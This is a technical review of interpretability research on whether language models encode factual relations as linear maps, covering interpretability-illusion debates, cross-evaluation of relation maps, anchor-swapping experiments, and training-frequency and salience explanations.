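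Makelov and colleagues expect such pairs to be common inside feed-forward parts. Their inner layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so the output matrix must map at least three quarters of the inner dimensions to zero. Those dimensions can still carry readable information about the prompt. In one experiment, they replaced a feed-forward part's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction that changed the model's behaviour.

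For factual recall, they used 40 pairs of facts from eight relations that GPT-2 XL knows, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in the inner layer of one feed-forward part, at the last token of the subject, so that swapping the values along it would make the model give the other fact's object. The trained directions often succeeded. But the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, and replacing the whole inner vector with the other subject's had almost no effect. If the model normally used this layer to distinguish the two facts, replacing the whole vector should have had at least as much effect as changing one direction in it.

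### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, accept that such directions exist but deny that they are illusions. They see the directions as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should be able to find.

They also argue that the test for an illusion wrongly flags faithful directions. In the copying network, the obvious faithful direction is (0, 0, 1), since the third value carries the input. Part of this direction doesn't affect the output, and when Wu and colleagues removed that part, the swap from 1 to 5 produced only 1.8 instead of 5. The faithful direction so tested keeps 20% of its effect, while the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, would keep 40%.

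Their calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. They write that rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the loss even larger, but the swap actually gives the full 5 after rescaling. The test still can't pick out the faithful direction in this network, because the suspect direction also gives 5 after rescaling. With a single output number, both directions reduce to a multiple of (0, 2, 1).

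Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels in this example are arbitrary, because rotating the hidden coordinates gives the suspect direction the same role as the faithful one. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as a feed-forward part and the residual stream. This is reasonable, but it makes the objection depend on treating the components as meaningful units.

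The reply's strongest criticism is of the factual-recall experiment. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues expect it to fail on other facts, and they call for training on many examples and testing on new ones. Makelov and colleagues partly agree. In the published conference version of the original paper, they write that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, joined them as a co-author for that version.

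### Does the objection apply to the inverted maps?

Hernandez and colleagues' edits avoid much of this. They computed each map from eight subjects and edited different subjects in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend editing there because everything a token's position passes on to later layers goes through it. Inserting the other subject's complete state also changes the answer, whereas the corresponding replacement in the feed-forward layer had almost no effect.

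Computing the map from derivatives also rules out disconnected directions, since the output doesn't respond to them, but it doesn't rule out dormant ones. In the copying network, the derivatives of the output are (0, 2, 1) for every input, so the map is exact and its faithfulness is perfect. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest change that raises the output from 1 to 5, which is (0, 1.6, 0.8). The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The dormant value supplies 3.2 of the increase of 4. The normal hidden values for an input of 5 are (5, 0, 5), which are very different from the edited ones.

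Even if the map is exact and the edit succeeds, the edited state may not resemble a natural one. Hernandez and colleagues describe s + Δs as an approximation of s′, and they take the similar success rates as evidence that the edit recovers s′. Success rates can't establish this, because quite different states may lead to the same answer. Comparing s + Δs with s′ directly would be more informative.

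Later work suggests that interventions often produce unnatural states. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also tested three common kinds of intervention in language models, including distributed alignment search, and each produced states outside the usual distribution.

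Whether this matters depends on the claim. A change that has no effect on later layers is harmless to a claim about the model's behaviour, but one that activates a hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally works. It may also alter behaviour on untested prompts. Grant and colleagues train their interventions to keep states closer to natural ones, which they present as a first step.

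Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem measurable by planting hidden pathways in four models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every normal test prompt but can become active when an edit pushes the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could switch them off and see whether a successful edit still worked. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two simple tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

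On the pronoun task, when distributed alignment search was trained on a model with planted pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. That figure excludes the best-hidden kind of pathway, which keeps every neuron within its normal range. So a search for successful edits will find ones that use an abnormal route if a convenient one exists. Measuring the edited state's distance from natural states did not help catch these cases. On the pronoun task, edits that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than genuine edits were, by the usual nearest-neighbour measure.

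Liu and Chen had more success with a check on the later layers. They limited each neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on abnormal activity by this measure. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on the is/are task when they barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal.

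These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary edits, though the check often misses pathways whose neurons all stay within their normal ranges. Liu and Chen also didn't test factual recall or inverted relation maps.

### What a successful edit proves

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists four results that together give strong evidence for a mechanism: restoring a state brings the behaviour back, removing the mechanism destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. For the relations that work well, Hernandez and colleagues have something close to three of these. Inserting a state transfers the answer, the map can often replace the later layers, and both results hold for new subjects.

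They did not try deleting from s the hundred or so directions that the map mainly uses. This would test whether the model loses the ability to name the instrument but can still name the birthplace. If it could still name the instrument, it would have another way to get the answer.

A successful edit shows that the subject's state can still affect the answer at that layer, and that directions computed from other subjects can control which object the model names. This rules out the serial-number scenario, in which changing the mapped coordinates would have done nothing. It doesn't show that the model normally distinguishes subjects along the edited directions, or that the step from s to o is affine, which has to be judged from the faithfulness scores.

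Hernandez and colleagues also leave open how specific the edit is. They checked by eye that the model still wrote fluent text, but their score measures only whether the model outputs the new object. After an edit that changes a landmark's country from France to Italy, the model might also change the language it associates with the place. That would be unsurprising if, as Christ and colleagues argue, maps for different relations often extract the same broad property, such as a country.

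## Do the maps encode relations or shared properties?

A map that takes the Colosseum to Italy might encode the relation between landmarks and their countries, or it might take anything to the country associated with it, including pizza to Italy. Testing each map only on subjects of its own relation can't distinguish these possibilities, so Christ and colleagues tested every map on the subjects of every other relation.

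### Trying each map on other relations

This procedure, which they call cross-evaluation, produces a table of 47 × 47 = 2,209 scores for the 47 relations of the original dataset. The score in row j and column l measures how often the map for relation j gives the right object for subjects of relation l. If every map worked only for its own relation, the scores on the diagonal would be high and all the others would be zero.

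In GPT-J the table mostly fits this pattern, but some scores off the diagonal exceed 70%. Three of the relations cover the gender that people stereotypically associate with a characteristic, a university degree or an occupation. Each of their maps scores about 65% on any of the three, and the occupation map scores higher on characteristics than the characteristic map does. The maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit score only about 30% on their own relations and about the same on each other's.

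Some overlaps have nothing to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives. Christ and colleagues suggest that this is because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective, as "strongest" may begin with "strong". If so, the first-letter map must often output the word's first token instead of its first letter.

The search for more overlaps used a larger dataset of 79 relations, many of which were meant to share a property. The table of scores showed blocks, groups of relations whose maps work for one another. One block contained relations whose objects are countries, such as the country of a landmark and the country where people speak a language. Another contained the antonyms of adjectives, nouns and other kinds of words. A third contained relations where the map only has to repeat part of the subject, such as the mathematician a theorem is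 named after. Relations with no common property scored zero on each other. The blocks also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX.

From this, Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, and do not encode specific relations.

Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, Christ and colleagues trained their maps to produce the true object and scored them against it. Such a map can use anything in the hidden state that correlates with the right answer, whether or not GPT-J uses it. The blocks therefore show which properties the same linear map can read from the hidden states, but the model may answer the corresponding questions in some other way.

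The gender scores are also less impressive than they look, because guessing between two answers is right half the time and the dataset has only 19 occupations, 30 characteristics and 38 degrees. Random guessing would get at least 12 of the 19 occupations (63%) right about 18% of the time.

Maps didn't always transfer between new relations grouped under the same property. They didn't transfer between the relations connected with age, such as the young of an animal and the age at which a famous person died. The gender relations split into two blocks, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of people such as actors and athletes. All the gender relations have the same two objects, "man" and "woman", so sharing a set of answers is not enough for a map to transfer fully. A map trained on occupations seems to use a different cue from one trained on names, and "gender" covers at least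 two things that the hidden states encode separately.

The antonym block fits the conclusion least well, because words don't share an opposite the way they share a country or a gender. Antonymy is the same relation for adjectives and nouns, so a map that handles both has arguably captured a relation.

### Replacing 47 maps with one small network

Christ and colleagues also asked how much information the maps contain between them. The 47 matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, hold about 788 million numbers. A much smaller system, called a tensor network, can replace them all. It stores no separate matrix for any relation and instead builds one when needed from shared parts:

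W = A(c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c₈M₈)B.

B reduces the subject vector from 4,096 numbers to 100, each M is a 100 by 100 matrix, and A expands the result back to 4,096 numbers. All relations share A, B and the eight Ms, and differ only in the weights c₁ to c₈, which another shared matrix computes from a vector representing the relation. Appending a 1 to every subject vector lets the network learn the constant b in the same way. The network has about 932,000 parameters at these sizes, though the researchers also tried other sizes. They trained all the parts together and left the language model unchanged.

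Networks with under a million parameters scored higher than the original Jacobian method, whose maps, computed from eight examples, averaged 41% accuracy against the true objects. The networks also beat simplified matrices trained separately for each relation. Sharing parts is more efficient than dividing a million parameters among 47 separate maps, which would limit each map's matrix to rank 2 at most, so its outputs could vary along only two directions.

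However, the comparison with the Jacobian maps favours the network, which was trained on the whole dataset and apparently scored on the same facts. Each Jacobian map was computed from only eight facts. Tests on new subjects are more informative. After training on three quarters of the subjects in the 79-relation dataset, the network averaged 42% on the rest, compared with 30% for a baseline that always gives a relation's most common object. The network beat this baseline for 49 relations, tied with it for 8 and did worse for 22. On the original dataset, it did at least as well as the baseline for 34 of the 47 relations.

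Shared properties can't fully explain why the maps compress so well. The original 47 relations overlap little in cross-evaluation, yet their maps still compress far more than separate low-rank matrices do. Christ and colleagues infer that the maps share some structure beyond common properties. One candidate is the conversion from the middle layers' encoding to the last layer's. Every map has to make this conversion, and A and B could do it for all of them.

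### Relations the network has never seen

The network builds each map from the relation's vector, so it can also build one for a relation it was not trained on. Christ and colleagues tested this by holding out 20 of the 79 relations. The maps beat the majority baseline for 15 of the 20, and for 12 they beat Jacobian maps computed from the relation's own examples.

The network succeeded only on relations so similar to one in the training data that the training relation's map would have worked just as well. It had learned to pick suitable existing maps rather than construct new ones. Christ and colleagues also let a small nonlinear network reshape the relation vectors first, but this did not substantially improve the results.

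The network did much better on arithmetic. They made 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", trained the network on three quarters of them and tested it on the rest, where it averaged 96%. When they replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the network could still memorise its training examples, but its accuracy on held-out examples fell drastically. So the network was using what the relation vectors encode about the numbers.

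These relations form a regular series, so a new "plus 6" would fall between "plus 5" and "plus 7", but "company to CEO" has no such neighboring relations. Still, the result shows that maps of this kind can be specific to a relation. They have to take 13 to 19 for "plus 6" and to 10 for "minus 3", which they could not do by extracting the same fixed property of 13 in both cases.

### Swapping the parts of a map

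Cross-evaluation always moves a complete map from one relation to another. In an experiment from October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues instead took maps apart. A map's output is the sum of two terms:

βWs + b.

The first is the subject term. In this experiment, the anchor is all of b, including the part that depends on the derivatives. If the anchor determines which relation the map expresses, replacing the subject term with another relation's should still give the original relation's answer.

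Suppose that for China the subject term gives Beijing 4 points, Shanghai 5 and Paris 0. The anchor of the capital map adds 3, 1 and 4 points, for totals of 7, 6 and 4, so Beijing scores highest. The anchor of the largest-city map adds 1, 3 and 2 points, for totals of 5, 8 and 2, so Shanghai scores highest. The subject term is the same for both relations. With the capital anchor alone, Paris would score highest for every country, because the anchor contains no information about the country.

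Rohweder and colleagues ran this test in OLMo-3-7B with two pairs of relations. The first pair was a country's capital and its largest city. They used 22 countries where these are different cities, so that one answer couldn't satisfy both relations, and where the model names both correctly. The second pair was an athlete's sport and position, for 24 athletes. As in the original method, they computed the maps from the model's derivatives, always leaving out the subject being tested. The table shows how often the top-ranked token was the first token of the true object.

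| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Paired relation's subject term | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The capital anchor still produced 12 capitals when combined with the subject term from the largest-city map, as many as with its own subject term. The unmodified map also produced 11 of these. The anchor alone produced none, so these answers need both terms, and the anchor shifted the result towards the capital.

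The results for athletes are weaker evidence, despite their higher counts. Sports and positions are different kinds of words, so the anchor only has to raise all sports above all positions, or the reverse. For countries, both answers are cities, and the anchor has to separate Beijing from Shanghai. Without any information about China, it can do this only if capitals share a property it can boost, such as a common direction among their unembedding vectors.

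The pattern doesn't depend on a particular choice of examples. Rohweder and colleagues computed 500 more anchors for each relation, each from eight subjects outside the test set. For all four relations, the borrowed subject term gave on average between one and two fewer correct answers than the map's own term.

The sample is small, though, and the capital map gave the correct capital for only 12 of the 22 countries. It was correct for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which are mentioned less often in text. For some of these the map returned the country's own name, and for Ivory Coast and Morocco it returned Paris. The researchers also chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier version of the experiment with the same athletes and some of the same countries.

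### How much of the relation is in the constant?

The subject term depends partly on the relation. With the largest-city anchor, swapping the map's own subject term for the capital map's lowered the count from 12 to 8. A subject term from a prompt about the country's currency did even worse, giving 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. So the matrix also helps select among a country's attributes, and the currency matrix evidently passes on less about cities than the matrices for the two city relations.

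Even so, half of the correct capitals is a lot for a term computed from a question about money. Rohweder and colleagues also tried a subject term from their entity lens, which uses a prompt that names no relation. It gave 7 capitals, 4 largest cities, 18 positions and 21 sports. When they took this term from the wrong subject, the counts fell to 0, 0, 6 and 3. The term therefore has to come from the right subject, though the prompt used to compute it need not name the relation being tested.

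If two relations had exactly the same matrix and differed only in their constants, their outputs would differ by the same vector for every subject:

(βWs + b₁) − (βWs + b₂) = b₁ − b₂.

Two footballers with identical outputs for "sport" would then have identical outputs for "position", even if one is a goalkeeper and the other a striker. This can't be exactly right for relations in general. But the test counts only top-ranked tokens, so the two footballers' outputs can differ even when "football" is ranked first in both. That difference may be enough to separate goalkeeper from striker once the other anchor is added.

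The constant matters much less for word forms. When Xia and Kalita tested the matrix alone, it did nearly as well as the full map. Without the constant, no separate term specifies whether "teach" should become "teacher" or "teaches", so either the matrix carries that information or predicting the first token, which is often the same for both, doesn't require it. The constant may therefore not play the same role in all relations as it does in the two pairs of relations that Rohweder and colleagues tested.

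Their result does fit a loose correspondence between the two terms of a map and the attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, in which relation heads supply much of the constant. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the strongest relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average, so those heads can't have been supplying information about the subject. One of the subject heads extracted many related facts about a country, including its currency and cities, so it could contribute to the subject terms of several relations. But Chughtai and colleagues did not compare capitals with other large cities, which the anchor has to distinguish here.

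Other experiments suggest that models partly separate the subject from the relation. Popovič and Färber cite earlier work that isolated information about the relation at the last token and transplanted it into other prompts.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies neurons in Llama 2 that are active for one of 12 relations, and tests which relations the model handles worse when those neurons are switched off. Although these neurons specialise in one relation, some of them also interfere with others.

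The prompt also contributes things that are not about the relation. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) restored a model's ability to produce a fact by inserting a hidden state from another request. In layer 4 of the small model Pythia-410M, a state from a request for the same fact gave the exact answer 96.3% of the time. States from requests about currency and population did almost as well, at 94.6% and 92.8%. Most of this effect came from the last token of the request, since a state that carried no entity still gave 73.4%. By layer 6, such a state gave only 2%, while states that carried an entity gave 70 to 78%. Some of what the model needs from the context thus seems to be common to many factual questions. An anchor, which averages the model's outputs over several subjects, could include both a general part like this and a part specific to the relation.

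### Do the two results conflict?

Christ and colleagues describe the maps as "property-based, rather than relation-specific", while Rohweder and colleagues write that the anchor captures the relation. Their experiments vary different things, so the two claims do not necessarily conflict.

The blocks for countries and gender contain relations with the same kind of answer but different kinds of subject. The dataset counts the country of a landmark and the country of a food as two relations, but a map that finds the country associated with a hidden state would be correct for both. These maps are interchangeable, which shows that they don't depend much on the type of subject, but not that they would give the same answer to two different questions about the same subject.

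Comparing capitals with largest cities does test this, and there the complete maps are specific to their relations. The capital map produced the capital for 12 of the 22 countries, where the two cities differ, so it can have produced the largest city for at most 10. Cross-evaluation on the original dataset would partly hide this difference, because the capital is also the largest city in 9 of the 18 countries that the two relations share. A perfect capital map would therefore score 50% on the largest cities of those 18 countries without confusing the two relations.

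The results are compatible if the matrix passes on a broad range of information about the subject, such as the cities associated with a country, and the constant helps select the kind of answer. Maps for the country of a landmark and the country of a food could then share both the matrix and the constant, while those for capitals and largest cities would share much of the matrix but differ in the constant. Nobody has tested this account directly. Christ and colleagues did not swap matrices and constants separately, and they trained their maps on true objects in GPT-J, whereas Rohweder and colleagues derived theirs from OLMo-3-7B's computation.

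The father and mother relations would be the most demanding test, because they share 748 subjects in the dataset and their answers are the same kind of name. Rohweder and colleagues could not use them because the maps for both relations almost never produce the right name, even with their own subject terms.

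## Why some relations fit a linear map and others do not

The same procedure produces a good linear map from countries to their capitals but an almost useless one from people to their fathers. Researchers have proposed two explanations for such differences. One is that a relation becomes linear when its subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. The other is that a map works when the subject's hidden state already represents the answer prominently, whatever question the prompt contains. Both could be true, because the facts that appear most often in the training text may also be the most prominent in the hidden state.

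### Frequency in the training text

Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested the first explanation in their 2025 study. The test requires models whose training text is public, so they used OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on a corpus called Dolma, and GPT-J, trained on a corpus called the Pile. For OLMo they also used eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The earliest had been trained on 41 billion tokens and the latest on 2 trillion.

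Because a text can state the same fact in many ways, the researchers counted how often the subject and object appear together, which earlier work had found to be a fairly accurate substitute for counting statements of the fact. Models train on text cut into sequences of fixed length, and for OLMo a co-occurrence meant that both names appeared in the same sequence. The search covered about 10,000 names and 2 trillion tokens, and took about a day on 900 processors. It gave a separate count for each checkpoint, based only on the text the model had read by then. The exact sequences were not available for GPT-J, so the researchers counted whole documents that contain both names. The two ways of counting gave very close results on OLMo's data.

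They computed the maps much as Hernandez and colleagues had, but chose β separately for each relation. They mainly measured linearity with the causality score. Early in training, a model often outputs the same token for every subject, and a map that also outputs that token gets a high faithfulness score without capturing the relation. Their causality score seems more lenient than the original, because they list a separate "hard" version that counts an edit only if it makes the new object the top token.

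Across 25 factual relations in OLMo, a relation's causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times its subject-object pairs co-occurred in the training text. The correlation was 0.66 with subject frequency alone and 0.59 with object frequency alone. There also seemed to be a threshold above which causality averaged more than 90%. It was about 1,100 average co-occurrences for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for OLMo-1B. The larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to tell.

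The threshold held at every checkpoint. The first checkpoint comes after about 2% of training. By then, a relation whose pairs co-occur 100,000 times in the full text has had about 2,000 of those co-occurrences. Such a relation can be almost fully linear at that point, so linearity does not depend on the length of training itself.

The checkpoints can't show that frequency is the cause. The counts for all relations grow roughly in proportion during training, so the relations that are frequent at the first checkpoint are mostly still frequent at the last. Any other difference between, say, capitals and constellations would therefore stay correlated with frequency. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to change how often the training text mentions a relation's facts while keeping everything else the same.

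Models also know frequent facts better, so the causality score may only reflect how well a model knows a relation. In the final OLMo models, a relation's causality score and the model's accuracy on it with five examples in the prompt were close, differing by 11 percentage points or less on average. But frequency predicted causality slightly better than it predicted accuracy (0.82 against 0.74 in OLMo-7B), and the two scores diverge for some relations. OLMo-7B names a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeed only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation co-occur only about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. A model can therefore learn rare facts without storing them in a form that one linear map can use.

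*LMEnt* (2025), which tracks mentions of people and things instead of matching their names as strings, finds that frequency alone does not explain which facts a model learns and which it forgets during training. It suggests that when a fact first appears in training may matter too.

### Estimating training counts from linearity

If frequent facts are more linear, it should be possible to use linearity to learn something about a model's training text, even when its developer keeps the text secret. Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested this with a random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The other also used faithfulness, causality and similar measures. Each version estimated counts for a relation it had not been trained on, and an estimate was considered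 correct if it fell within a factor of ten of the true count.

For OLMo-7B, the predictor that used linearity measures estimated object frequency correctly about 70% of the time. It was typically off by a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 without those measures. Scrambling the hard causality score lowered accuracy by about 15 points, more than scrambling any other measure.

The more practical test was to train the forest on one language model and apply it to the other, as one would when applying it to a model whose training text is secret.

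| Count to estimate | Tested on | With linearity measures | Without them | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject-object pairs | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject-object pairs | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The margins of error are mostly 8 to 16 points, so the only clear gain is for objects in GPT-J. The pairs gained little, even though co-occurrence had the highest correlation with causality, because their counts lie close together and the average is already a good guess. The correlation of 0.82 also concerns the average count of a whole relation, while this test involves predicting the count of each individual pair. Linearity thus carries some information about training frequency, but not enough to recover how often a particular fact appears.

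### What the subject's state already represents

Rohweder and colleagues looked for an explanation in the subject's hidden state. They started from the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens multiplies a hidden state by the average Jacobian from its layer to the last one, computed over 1,000 prompts and many positions in the text. It then applies the unembedding to list the words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

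The entity lens is a narrower version for one kind of subject, such as countries. To build it, Rohweder and colleagues put several reference countries into the prompt "X is known for" and computed the Jacobian J from each one's hidden state to the model's output. For another country with state s, the lens computes

average of Jᵢs

and applies the unembedding to the result. This is the same calculation as the subject term of a relation's map, except that the prompt mentions no relation. Nobody tells the lens which question the researchers will ask later, or what the possible answers are. They left out the anchor, so the lens needs no β.

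They also tried a contrastive version, which first subtracts each reference country's state:

average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

The contrastive version was meant to use subtraction to isolate what distinguishes a subject from others of its kind, so that Russia would yield "vodka" and "Kremlin" but not "Europe". But the subtraction can also remove the correct answer. For 61 French speakers, "French" had a median rank of 47 when none of the eight reference people were French and 665 when all eight were. Without the subtraction, the ranks were 64 and 55, respectively. The researchers therefore prefer the version without subtraction, although their main result uses the contrastive one.

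To score a relation, they asked the model the relation's question for each subject and looked up the rank of the model's answer in the lens's output. The median rank was about 7th for capitals and about 32,000th for CEOs. They compared the median ranks for their 28 relations with the faithfulness of ordinary relation maps.

In OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation was 0.74, or 0.77 for the plain version. So one can predict fairly well whether a linear map will work for a relation from how prominent its answers are when the prompt includes no request for them. Eleven of the 28 relations are about people, but the result does not depend on them, since the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out each kind of subject in turn.

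Rohweder and colleagues call this prominence "salience" and conclude that linearity depends largely on the subject's state, not on the relation. This conclusion fits their finding that a subject term computed for one relation often works for another. But the lens and the maps are built in nearly the same way, from averaged derivatives of the same model. For example, if derivatives approximate the model badly for obscure people, both will fail on relations about obscure people, and their scores will correlate for that reason alone.

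Checking freely generated text avoids this problem because it uses no derivatives. The researchers had the model write 90 tokens after "X is best known for" and another 90 after "Here are some facts about X. First,", then checked whether a distinctive word from the true object appeared in either text. Such a word appeared 96% of the time for a city's country, 56% for a landmark's country, 29% for a country's capital and 11% for a person's father.

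Over the 14 relations tested, these rates had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the entity lens had the true object in its top five. Their rank correlation with the faithfulness of the relation maps, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.70. What the model writes unprompted therefore predicts faithfulness nearly as well as the lens does, though it was tested on half as many relations. A clear exception is the largest city of a country, which the model mentioned for only 21% of countries even though the map's faithfulness is 92%.

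### How stable the result is

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the analysis in six other models. They also tried a plain readout, which applies the unembedding to the subject's state without a Jacobian. The table shows how well each predicts faithfulness.

| Model | Entity lens (contrastive) | Plain readout |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
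| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The correlation is positive in all seven models, but it is highest in OLMo-3-7B, the main example. The plain readout does better than the entity lens in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J and equally well in Mistral. The plain readout also measures how visible the answer is in the subject's state, so this result does not count against salience, but it does mean that the entity lens is not always the best way to measure salience.

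The attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues used to measure enrichment, did not work as a predictor of faithfulness. The correlation was close to zero in four models and clearly negative in the other three. For a linear map to fit, the particular answer evidently has to be prominent among the facts that the state contains about the subject, however many there are.

The results also depend on how the prompt is written. In Qwen3 8B, the prompt "X is known for" at first gave a correlation of only 0.34. The researchers noticed that hidden states at the start of a text were unusually large, so they put a line break before the name, which raised the correlation to 0.66. Other wordings gave correlations from 0.24 ("X is") to 0.73 ("Entity: X is known for"). The researchers also added the line break in GPT-J, Pythia and the larger Qwen model.

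Two relations, the birth years and election years of US presidents, had an even larger effect. OLMo-3-7B's tokenizer splits a year such as 1743 into a space, "174" and "3". Only the first token counts, so the map and the model agreed every time by predicting a space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered faithfulness to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years, and raised the overall correlation from 0.42 to 0.74. The correction was justified, but it shows how much two of the 28 relations can change the correlation.

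The faithfulness scores are probably too high, by an amount that may differ between relations, because Rohweder and colleagues tuned each map on the same subjects they used to score it. Some relations also had fewer than ten subjects left for testing.

Salience only weakly predicts which facts within a relation a map gets right, although it should predict them if it explains why maps work. The researchers compared the rank of the model's answer in the lens with its rank in the relation map's output, fact by fact. The correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.66 across relations, with a median of 0.24. They attribute these low values to flaws in the data, such as ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens. For now, the evidence that salience matters comes almost entirely from differences between relations.

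### Salience and frequency in the same model

OLMo-3's training text is public, so Rohweder and colleagues could compare the two explanations directly. They counted the documents that mention each subject, each object and both together.

| Predictor of faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Entity lens | 0.74 |
| Documents mentioning the object | 0.57 |
| Documents mentioning both | 0.46 |
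| Documents mentioning the subject | 0.14 |

Salience predicts faithfulness better than any of the counts. Co-occurrence is a much worse predictor than in the study by Merullo, Smith and colleagues, where it was the best at 0.82. This may reflect differences between the studies rather than a failed replication. Merullo, Smith and colleagues predicted the causality score, which tends to be less strict than faithfulness, and they used only factual relations. Rohweder and colleagues included associations such as the gender typical of a name. They also counted two names as co-occurring if both appeared anywhere in a document, even thousands of words apart.

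The share of a subject's documents that also mention the object is closer to the intended meaning of salience, because it measures how strongly the text associates the object with the subject. Its correlation with faithfulness was 0.45 or 0.55, depending on the averaging method.

Salience might still be a by-product of frequency, since objects that appear often in the text could be prominent in many hidden states. Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the probability the model assigns to each answer token in general, and the correlation stayed at 0.76. But that probability, unlike the document counts, was unrelated to faithfulness, and the paper does not report a control for the counts.

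Their published figures are enough to set a limit, however. Write a for the correlation between the lens and faithfulness, b for the one between object frequency and faithfulness, and x for the unreported one between the lens and object frequency. The correlation between the lens and faithfulness that remains after controlling for object frequency is

(a − bx) / √((1 − b²)(1 − x²)).

With a = 0.74 and b = 0.57, this stays above 0.55 for every possible x, so in this sample the lens measures something that object frequency does not. But if x were about 0.78, object frequency would add nothing to what the lens already predicts. With only 28 relations, both statements are uncertain for relations in general.

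The two explanations fit together if frequent pairing in the text makes an answer prominent in the subject's state, and this prominence makes a linear map work. As this account would predict, the maps for capitals and largest cities did worse on countries that texts mention less often, but neither study tested the account by changing the frequencies. Linearity does seem to be more than a proxy for simpler properties. Mehri and Schütze (2026) report in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* that, across 70 relations, the predictions made from linear readability hold after controlling for subject frequency and the number of answers.

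### The number of possible answers

Predicting "man" or "woman" with a linear map is easier than predicting the right father among hundreds. Hernandez and colleagues noted that faithfulness tends to be higher for relations where random guessing does better.

Rohweder and colleagues measured this by the average number of subjects that share an object, which is 189 for landmarks and their continents and 1 for countries and their capitals. On its own, this number predicts faithfulness only weakly, with a correlation of 0.36. But it helps to predict where the entity lens will be wrong. The researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a relation's faithfulness from its lens score. The more subjects shared an object, the more the actual faithfulness tended to exceed the prediction, with a correlation of 0.60. These are the largest errors in each direction:

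| Relation | Faithfulness | Difference from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Name to gender | 53% | +29 points |
| Person to university | 59% | +26 points |
| Landmark to continent | 92% | +24 points |
| Company to CEO | 5% | −26 points |
| Person to mother | 7% | −30 points |
| Person to father | 7% | −38 points |

Their explanation is that when there are few possible answers, a map can be right even if the answer isn't salient. For example, nobody is known for having a woman's name, but if the anchor raises "man" and "woman" above all other words, the subject term only has to determine which of the two ranks higher.

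For a linear map to be right, the correct answer has to beat every rival. Suppose it beats each one 99% of the time, independently. With 23 rivals, as for the 24 capitals in the dataset, the map is right 0.99²³ ≈ 79% of the time. With 967 rivals, as for the fathers, it is right less than once in 10,000 attempts. Real comparisons are not independent, so accuracy would fall less sharply, but small errors in a map matter far more when there are many similar candidates.

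The three relations that exceed their predictions are weak evidence that a map can read a non-salient answer. OLMo-3-7B's answer to the university question starts with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always gave this token would reach 59% faithfulness. Similarly, most landmarks in the continent relation are in Antarctica. Lu and colleagues warn that faithfulness can be inflated when the model and the map keep producing the same default token. In such cases, a high score shows only that the map reproduces the model's usual output.

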